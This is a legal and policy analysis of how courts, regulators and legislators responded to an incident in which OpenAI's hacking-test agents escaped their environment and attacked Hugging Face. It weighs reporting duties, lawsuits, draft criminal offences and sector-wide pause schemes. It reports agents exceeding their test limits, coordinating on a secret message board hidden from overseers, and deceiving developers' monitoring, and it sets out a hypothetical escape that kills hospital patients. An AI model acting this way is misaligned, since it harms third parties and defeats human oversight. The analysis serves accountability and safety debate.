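The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed closing this gap by treating an AI's conduct as the company's own when the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour that could be hard to prove. The benefit condition would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test and spoiled results that the company wanted.

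### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Even the duty to report incidents, the mildest of the enforcement rules, may not have applied. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all define a reportable incident the same way. Only SB 53 was in force in July. Nobody was injured, so the only category of reportable incident that might have applied was the one for models that deceive their developers.

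That category has three parts:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, since the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This was arguably true, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to see whether agents would attack a real company.
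- The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

That analysis dates from July, before METR and Redwood Research had described the secret message board. The discovery of the board makes deception easier to argue, and the number of agents involved makes the third part somewhat easier to argue too. But OpenAI and its outside investigators took more than a month to publish a full account, and SB 53's deadline is 15 days. A company can't easily decide in that time whether an incident meets a definition that depends on facts it hasn't yet established. It also has an interest in deciding that the incident doesn't meet it.

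Officials might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI volunteered more than that in public. The company also reported the incident to the AI Office, the European Union's regulator for advanced models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Voluntary disclosure has limits. California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right, the public knew about only about a third of the cases. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report losses of control even when nobody is hurt, and that the narrow definitions be kept for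 more burdensome duties.

### The victim's decision not to sue

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for damages, but instead partnered with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the AI industry. A lawsuit would have taken years and made an enemy of a powerful company, and the losses to recover were probably modest. OpenAI may also have compensated Hugging Face privately.

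Civil suits are a less reliable deterrent to catastrophes when victims have reasons not to sue. Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages in near misses, for instance, depends on someone suing. In the most prominent near miss so far, the main victim had good commercial reasons not to sue, and other AI companies would often be in the same position.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress let consumers sue under the hacking law when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. That law already lets some victims sue, but they have to show that the defendant broke it, which raises the problem of intent again. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks. Neither change would have forced Hugging Face to sue, and a rule limited to injuries and deaths wouldn't have applied to this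 attack. Consumers whose data leaked would have less reason than Hugging Face to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but most of them would have lost very little.

### What the authorities did

The first official response came from the states. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, of earlier incidents and of any staff complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all tests of advanced hacking until it had shown it could run them safely.

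That last request resembled a stop order but had no legal force. The attorneys general would have had to persuade a court to make it binding. It also isn't clear that a complete halt would have been wise, since developers use these tests to find out whether a model can hack before releasing it to the public. Better containment would have made more sense than stopping the tests.

Alabama went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an inquiry into whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer-protection laws, including the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The title names OpenAI's chief executive, but the subpoena is addressed to the company. Consumer-protection law is an odd fit because Hugging Face wasn't harmed as a customer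 of OpenAI. The states used it because it is broad and their attorneys general already enforce it.

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman a letter with 16 questions about the attack, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley also invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September, but Altman declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the preceding weeks. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House the day before the hearing, which President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley wanted something a court could enforce. He and Senator Chris Murphy were planning a bill, the AI Agent Accountability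 Act, to make developers liable for their agents' hacking.

Ohm told the senators that existing civil law could already address part of the problem. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and state tort law is flexible enough to cover new technologies. But the commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can order the company to change its behaviour and then seek fines if the company disobeys.

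California took the strongest action. It served OpenAI with its own subpoena on the day of the hearing and sued the company on 16 November. The lawsuit relies on two general laws, which prohibit unfair competition and public nuisances (conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares). The state argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses the company of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards.

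These claims avoid most of the obstacles in criminal law. California doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, and it has to meet only the lower civil standard of proof. If it wins, the judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the unlawful practices. A broad enough order would have much the same effect as a stop order.

The nuisance claim is less certain, because courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. California cities and counties won nuisance claims against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a large nuisance award against an opioid manufacturer. A judge might also doubt that a private company's test interfered with a right of the general public, because the known damage was to a few organisations.

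The fines California seeks could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead found that both had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion.

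OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The objection to being singled out has some force, given the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, although neither company is known to have had an incident on this scale. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. None of these allegations has been proved, and the suit was three weeks old in early December.

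The European Commission has moved more slowly but has a law written for AI. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was already looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month.

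Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sealed environment, but the test reached another company's servers, so the exemption can be argued either way. Timing may also complicate enforcement, because the attack came in July and the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August, although their duties under the Act had started a year earlier.

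### How large the fines are

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two state laws that take effect in January. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main means of enforcement |
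|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on access to the EU market |

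California and New York apply their fines to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth. The equivalent for someone who earns $50,000 a year is a $100 fine. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue.

The European fine rises with a company's turnover. For a turnover of €500 million, 3% is €15 million, and for €50 billion it is €1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

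A fine that size could change the developer's decision, discussed earlier, about whether to buy a $300 million safeguard. If the developer had revenue of $50 billion and skipping the safeguard broke the EU's rules, the largest possible fine would be $1.5 billion. The safeguard would then be worth buying if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount were above 20%. By contrast, even 80 separate violations of SB 53 would cost at most $80 million, much less than the safeguard.

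California could arguably have sued under SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, since the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. But the complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws. Those laws probably appealed to the state partly because they let a court order changes and take away profits, whereas SB 53 mostly offers a fine too small to matter much to OpenAI.

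California has since passed two more AI safety laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up independent assessments of new models and a register of AI auditors. These should make violations easier to find. Neither contains a shutdown requirement like the one in the vetoed SB 1047.

### Whether any law reaches individuals

The fines in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act apply to the developer, and none of these laws would send an executive to prison for a failure like the one at Hugging Face. California's lawsuit doesn't name any executives. It lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common way to let a plaintiff add people or companies later, but the suit is civil, so at worst they would have to obey a court order and pay money.

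Ordinary criminal law applies to executives, and it punishes a cover-up more readily than the original failure. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Once Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, an OpenAI executive who deleted the agents' records to hide the cause would have risked far more than one who had approved the test. Nobody has accused OpenAI of destroying records, though California says the company withheld information.

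This gives executives a good reason not to hide an incident that investigators already know about, but much less reason to look for incidents nobody has noticed. Failing to search old test records for break-ins isn't obstruction, and a company that does search them may give its opponents evidence to use in court.

### What would change if people died

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the mild response is a poor guide to what authorities would do after an attack that killed thousands. Some of the gaps would disappear. A developer would clearly have to report the deaths, and bereaved families would have no business relationship with the developer to protect. Politicians would be under enormous pressure to act, and might use emergency powers that nobody considered in July.

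If people died, homicide law would also apply, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hack a computer. In most US states an unintended killing is involuntary manslaughter if it results from recklessness or criminal negligence. If OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital's computers during the same test and patients had died, prosecutors could have asked whether it was criminally negligent to run thousands of hacking agents without reliable monitoring. The people who approved the test might have had the guilty mind that the agents lacked.

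A conviction would be far from certain. Prosecutors would have to identify who was responsible among the people who designed, approved and monitored the test, and prove that their decisions caused the deaths. Defence lawyers would argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. That argument has weakened since July, because every frontier developer now knows that agents can escape from a test and attack real organisations.

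The evidence could also be harder to get. OpenAI acknowledged within days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it later published detailed reports. A company whose leaders faced manslaughter charges would have a strong reason to admit nothing. Police could, however, get a search warrant and seize the records instead of waiting months for the company to answer a subpoena.

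## Draft offences that would reach executives

Prosecutors usually need a person who knew what was going on, and there may be no such person when an AI agent does the harm. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing (placing fake orders to mislead other traders) is legal, and then does it on a large scale. A trader who did this knowingly could get up to ten years in prison, but in this example no human knew. The staff who trained or supervised the agent were negligent at worst, which isn't enough for a spoofing conviction.

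Legislators could get around this problem in four ways, only some of which would put an executive in prison. They could punish executives who had the power to prevent a violation, punish companies for weak precautions, extend hacking law to people who build and run agents, or ban the most dangerous systems outright.

### Earlier attempts

An early version of California's SB 1047 would have made developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with it. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, but it requires knowingly making a false statement. An executive who honestly misjudged a model, or who told the truth about a reckless decision, would not have committed perjury. Critics still warned that founders could go to prison. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. The governor vetoed the bill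 a month later for other reasons.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also included criminal penalties in a model federal bill in 2024. The next year, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy worked together on the GUARD Act, which would create new crimes for companies whose AI for minors solicits or produces sexual content (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). These crimes are much easier to define than a catastrophic failure because the forbidden output is easy to recognise.

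### Punishing the officer who could have prevented it

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about food and drugs. The defendant in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) ran a company that shipped mislabelled drugs, and the one in *United States v. Park* (1975) ran a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse. Park knew about the rats, had told subordinates to deal with them, and argued that he could do nothing more. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't fixed it.

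Prosecutors have to prove that the company broke the rule and that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation. They don't have to prove that the officer knew about it or was careless. The main defence is that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation. If the officer produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had that power. The maximum penalty depends on the rule. Under federal food and drug law it is one year in prison for a first offence and three for a repeat offence or one meant to mislead, though neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison.

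The responsible corporate officer doctrine can't reach AI executives by itself, because it only extends offences that a legislature has already written. Congress has made it a crime to ship adulterated food, but not to test hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment. It would have to write that offence first, and could then follow the Clean Water Act, whose criminal provisions expressly cover "any responsible corporate officer".

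Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues for something similar in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, drawing on experience running a hair-supplement company under personal legal responsibility. Tsetis writes that the company had a checklist of what to test, but personal responsibility made its leaders worry about whatever wasn't on the list and ensured that bad news reached them early. One founder's memory is weak evidence, though the incentive is plausible when ignorance is no excuse. Tsetis would punish only leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, and leaves open whether the punishment should be criminal. The doctrine is considerably harsher, because it can convict an officer who did none of those things.

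### Punishing the company for weak precautions

Slabe proposes a failure-to-prevent offence, which would make a company criminally liable for failing to prevent harm caused by its AI system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, but not what any employee knew or intended. Deployment includes internal use, so a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would count. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

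The model is section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation is guilty under that section if someone associated with it, such as an employee, commits fraud to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable. The maximum penalty is an unlimited fine.

Britain's section 199 offence starts with a human fraudster, whose dishonesty makes the conduct criminal. An AI agent can't supply that dishonesty, so Slabe's version uses the amount of harm instead. The company would be guilty of failing to prevent something that isn't itself a crime, and its liability would depend heavily on where the law set the harm threshold. If the threshold were 100 deaths, a grossly careless developer whose agents killed 90 people would have committed no offence.

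The proposal would punish only the company, and it sets no maximum penalty. Slabe suggests a court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and put it on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. These orders might matter more than any fine. A legislature could also extend the offence to individuals. British workplace safety law lets courts convict directors when their consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence. Slabe earlier worked on Australian workplace manslaughter laws under which officers face up to 25 years in prison.

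Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to count an AI's acts as the company's own would also make only the company liable, not its executives. The best argument for it is that a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing staff with software. A bank whose human trader spoofs the market is guilty of a crime, and it seems wrong that the bank would be innocent if it gave the same job to an AI agent. Diamantis would extend the rule that companies are criminally liable for their employees' acts, which dates from 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that an employee had paid.

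Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, expects such cases to depend on whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. It suggests that companies write codes of conduct for their agents, but these might not help much, since US courts can convict a company even when the employee disobeyed instructions. Diamantis proposes inferring a guilty state of mind from a pattern of conduct. That would suit a trading agent that spoofs thousands of times, but it might not suit a catastrophe, which may happen only once.

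### Extending hacking law to those who build and run agents

Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators planned to introduce it.

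The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that the existing Act might already be enough, because prosecutors could call it reckless to set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards disabled. Prosecutors would still have to prove an intentional break-in, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. The bill would settle the question with separate rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them.

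*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a bill from US senators that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An operator would be liable for running an agent that it knew would recklessly cause hacking damage or losses. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards against this. Prosecutors would have to show that the safeguards fell short, unless the bill shifted the burden of proof.

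Roll Call described Hawley's plan differently, as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. The difference matters for a developer that never tested whether its agents could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the developer would be guilty if any competent company would have run the test, even if skipping it was an honest mistake. Under a recklessness standard, the developer could avoid liability because it didn't know its agents could hack.

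A frontier developer that tests its own agents is both developer and operator, so prosecutors could choose whichever rule was easier to prove. 葉's account gives no new maximum sentence. Under the existing Act, recklessly damaging a computer is punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence. Intentional damage can bring a life sentence if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

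Murphy has said that executives whose products cause damage could face prison. That would depend on the definitions of "developer" and "operator". If these cover only the company, prosecutors would need another way to charge the person who approved the test. A conspiracy charge wouldn't work against an executive who never wanted a break-in, because conspiracy requires intending the crime to happen.

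Johnson reported that Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who rejected a charge under the current Act, also doubts that amending it would help. Hacking law is meant to be technology-neutral, and special rules for AI agents would depart from that. Hawley answers that agents are products. If a company builds one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, he argues, the company should be responsible for the damage, as it would be for a badly made machine.

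### Banning the systems themselves

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is the harshest of the drafts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

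Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The bill's text also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. The term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, whether inside a company or in public.

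The crime would therefore require no harm. Prosecutors would have to show only recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously ignored a substantial risk that the system had a banned trait. Keeping the system safely contained would be no defence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the penalties would cover attempts to violate or get around the ban and the pause. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

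The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law punishes private individuals more severely for that crime, with at least 25 years in prison, but only if they take part knowingly. S. 5493 would set a somewhat lower sentence and a much lower standard of fault, for a technology that is far harder to recognise than a bomb.

The corporate death penalty dissolves a company and distributes its assets to its creditors and, if anything is left, its shareholders. Shareholders would lose no more than they would from a fine that took everything the company owned, so the threat of dissolution after a catastrophe would deter them no better than the threat of such a fine. Its advantage is that a court could impose it before any accident, while the shares were still worth a great deal.

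Dissolving a developer might not remove the danger, however. Under the bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but a frontier developer also owns chips, data centres and ordinary models, and its rivals would be the obvious buyers. Its engineers could join those rivals within weeks. Dissolution is also hard to undo. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a conviction in 2002, and almost nothing was left of it when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

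Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, support the full ban even though it could send people in their jobs to prison.

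### One decision under each law

Suppose a developer plans to run 5,000 agents in a hacking test. The head of containment emails the chief operating officer to say that agents have twice escaped from the same environment, and recommends a two-week delay to fix it. The chief operating officer replies that the test can't be delayed and approves it. The agents escape and disable the computers at dozens of hospitals, and 70 patients die.

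| Law | The chief operating officer | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine, if Congress had made unsafe testing an offence | Guilty of unsafe testing; up to one year if Congress copied food and drug law | Guilty of unsafe testing |
| Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence | Not covered | Guilty if the threshold is 70 deaths or fewer, unless it proves its precautions were reasonable |
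| AI Agent Accountability Act | Guilty of a hacking offence only if the definitions cover individuals | Probably guilty of a hacking offence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Guilty of developing or deploying a banned system if the model had a listed trait and the officer was reckless about it; up to 20 years | Guilty on the same basis; dissolution |

None of these convictions would be for killing anyone. Under the superintelligence ban, the officer would be just as guilty if the agents had stayed in their test environment and no patient had died. Under the hacking bill, the crime would be the break-in, and the deaths would mainly affect the sentence.

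The email is important under most of these laws. It would make it very hard for the company to prove that its precautions were reasonable, and it shows that the developer knew its agents could break out. It would also help prove recklessness under the superintelligence ban, since an agent that keeps escaping may well have a listed trait. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors wouldn't need the email. They could also convict a chief executive who had the power to stop the test, even one who had never heard of it.

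Under that doctrine, the head of containment has a complete defence if the job carried no authority to cancel a test. If the job did carry that authority, they could be guilty despite having written the warning, because emailing a warning isn't the same as cancelling the test. That is harsh on the one person who tried to prevent the disaster, but it might save lives, because the next person in the job would know that a warning wasn't enough.

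Only ordinary homicide law would punish the officer for the deaths themselves, and the email makes such a case stronger. Just Security compares reckless developers to a dog owner in California whose two huge dogs killed a neighbour. The owner had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 incidents, and a jury found the owner guilty of second-degree murder. The officer had fewer warnings, one email and two escapes, but they were specifically about what went wrong. According to the guide, a developer would be at risk if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of serious harm and refused to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. On these facts, manslaughter looks like a realistic charge, but murder would probably be hard to prove.

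Diamantis's rule would leave the officer's position unchanged, and the company could argue that the agents hadn't acted for its benefit.

### Definitions that current models may already meet

US courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to tell in advance what they forbid. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is a serious problem under this test, since almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead there. The list of six traits helps, but "greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold.

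The listed traits may also cover models already in use. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If those descriptions are right, every leading developer would be breaking the law the day it took effect. A university that keeps a copy of a capable open model might be breaking it too, because the bill also bans possession.

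The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, whereas Fortune's account mentions only systems that exceed it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a person. Astra might therefore already fall under the ban as the sponsors summarize it, but not as Fortune describes it.

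Supporters can reply that the definition is deliberately broad enough to cover the most advanced current models, because they want to pause advanced development. The recklessness requirement would also protect people who had no reason to suspect that their system had a banned trait. This is a fair defence of the pause, but a weaker defence of 20-year sentences for breaching it. Congress could keep the pause and narrow the crime by having the new department name the models it covers and order developers to stop. Only people who knowingly disobeyed would go to prison, and developers would know which models were covered without having to guess what "could lead to" means.

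### Severe penalties with little proof of fault

The Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. When a statute doesn't mention fault and the sentence is severe, judges presume that Congress meant to require a guilty state of mind. In 1994, the Court held that a man facing up to ten years in prison for possessing an unregistered machine gun could be guilty only if he knew that the gun could fire automatically.

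The responsible corporate officer doctrine stays within this limit only if its sentences are short. A one-year maximum is defensible for an executive who could have prevented a violation but didn't know of it, but a 20-year maximum wouldn't be. The doctrine is therefore awkward to use against catastrophes, because courts would insist on proof of fault before imposing the long sentences a catastrophe would justify.

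Strict rules are easier to defend for executives in dangerous industries than for ordinary gun owners. People who run frontier AI companies choose to do so, are extremely well paid, know that their product could kill thousands, and can hire as many inspectors as they like. Congress can also set a lower standard if it says so plainly, because the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind is only a way of reading unclear statutes. Congress has done this for ship captains, who can get up to ten years in prison if their negligence causes a death.

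The superintelligence ban requires at least recklessness, so it is easier to defend on this point than its severity suggests. The "should have known" rule in 葉's account of the hacking bill is harder to defend if it carries long sentences. Congress could grade the offence, with a year or two in prison for negligence and much longer terms for recklessness.

### Making the company prove its innocence

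Slabe's draft offence would make the company prove that it took reasonable care. This seems to depart from the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt. A developer that had been careful but kept poor records could be convicted.

The argument for making the defendant prove the defence is that the developer has the evidence, since it can call its own engineers and produce its own test results. US courts generally allow a legislature to put the burden of a true defence on the defendant, as long as prosecutors still prove every element of the crime. Slabe's draft fits that rule in form, but its weakness is that the elements alone describe an accident, so nearly all of the blame depends on what the defendant has to disprove.

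Courts are more willing to accept a reversed burden of proof when the defendant can't be imprisoned. The English Court of Appeal upheld one for workplace safety offences in 2002 partly because the defendant didn't face prison. Because Slabe's offence punishes only the company, its reversed burden is much easier to justify. A legislature that added executives to the offence should make prosecutors prove the individual's fault, even if the company still had to prove its precautions.

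### Junior staff and scapegoats

Criminal investigations tend to end with charges against whoever was closest to the accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver and declined to charge the company. In an AI company, the equivalent might be the engineer who set up the test network. The superintelligence ban carries this risk because it applies to any person who develops or deploys a banned system, which covers thousands of employees. A young researcher is also easier to convict than a chief executive with expensive lawyers.

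The responsible corporate officer doctrine was designed to hold senior people liable, since it depends on authority and not on who typed the command. But a company could exploit it by hiring a well-paid safety officer who has an impressive title but no real power, and who would take the blame if something went wrong. Courts could address this by looking at who was able to stop the test. If the safety officer asked for a delay and the chief operating officer refused, the chief operating officer plainly had that power.

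Legislators could also exempt everyone below a certain rank unless they had lied or hidden evidence. Some guilty engineers would go free, but that seems worth accepting because the staff who know most about a failure would have a strong reason to help investigators.

### Safety reports as evidence

In the United States, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself belongs to individuals, so companies can't use it to withhold their records. It also doesn't usually protect an email that somebody wrote voluntarily before any investigation began. Prosecutors could therefore obtain the chief operating officer's reply about the schedule in almost any case.

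An executive whom the law forces to write and sign a report on an incident, and who could go to prison for what it describes, has a reasonable claim to stay silent. A legislature can avoid this problem by barring prosecutors from using the report, or evidence found through it, against the person who wrote it. Prosecutors could still build a case from other evidence and charge the executive for lying in the report. California's abandoned perjury provision would have suited such a system because it threatened executives only with punishment for dishonesty.

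The promise would let some guilty people escape conviction. An executive could confess to everything in a report and then argue that the rest of the evidence had come from it, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. But when the same fault may exist at several other companies, learning about it quickly probably matters more than one conviction.

It would also leave staff with a reason not to put warnings in writing before an accident. The case against the chief operating officer would have been much weaker if the head of containment had raised the danger in person, and lawyers would soon advise everyone to do that. A law could counter this by requiring a written safety assessment before each dangerous test and making it a crime to run the test without one, so that keeping silent would be legally riskier than recording the dangers candidly.

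### Prosecutors who choose their targets

The president can fire the US Attorney General, and might use these laws against a company that had criticised the administration or backed an opponent. Enforcement policy can also change quickly. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", but another administration could take the opposite view. According to 葉, the hacking bill would also let state attorneys general prosecute. Most of them are elected and many hope for higher office, so they would have a political incentive to prosecute a famous AI executive.

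Courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. A defendant generally has to show that prosecutors spared others in the same position and that they chose the defendant for an improper reason, such as race or political opinion. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, there may be nobody else in the same position.

An administration could use any serious criminal law against companies it dislikes, but legislators don't abolish fraud or tax crimes for that reason. Giving states the power to prosecute also reduces the opposite risk, that a friendly administration will protect a favoured company. Congress could reduce the remaining risk by requiring an independent safety board to find a violation before anyone brings charges, and by setting a time limit for prosecution that outlasts one presidency.

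Prosecutors also have more room for favouritism when more people are breaking the law. If the only crime were approving a test after a written warning, a president who disliked a company would have to wait until someone there approved such a test. If the law instead banned a trait that every leading developer already had in a model, the president could target any of them as soon as the law took effect.

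## Draft laws for halting and reviewing the whole sector

A criminal case against a developer's leaders could take years, and rival companies might be running models with the same fault the whole time. A sector-wide safety review is meant to find such faults within days or weeks.

A law for halting and reviewing the whole sector has to specify what triggers a review, which companies and models it covers, who orders it and who investigates. It also has to specify what must stop during the review, what a company has to show before restarting, and how a company can appeal.

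*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) predates all the current bills and has the most complete design. It proposes that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would all restart only after an investigation, once their models met a safety threshold.

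*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system for models already on the market. A company would report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would help contain the incident, look for its cause, and make every company with the same weakness fix it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model.

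### What triggers a halt

Alaga and Schuett propose a halt as soon as a model fails its tests, before it does any harm. That is early enough to prevent a disaster, but a company might train its models to pass the tests without making them safer. They suggest keeping some tests secret to make this harder. They don't specify how badly a model must fail to trigger a halt, and say only that halts should be rare.

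Under Ortega's proposal, a company would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, with its evidence that the model is safe. Any event that weakens a claim in this document would count as an incident. If the company had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur attack the power grid, and someone then used it to try, the company would have to report this even if the attack failed. The rule would cover many near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out. Its weakness is that a company could reduce what it has to report by claiming less. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

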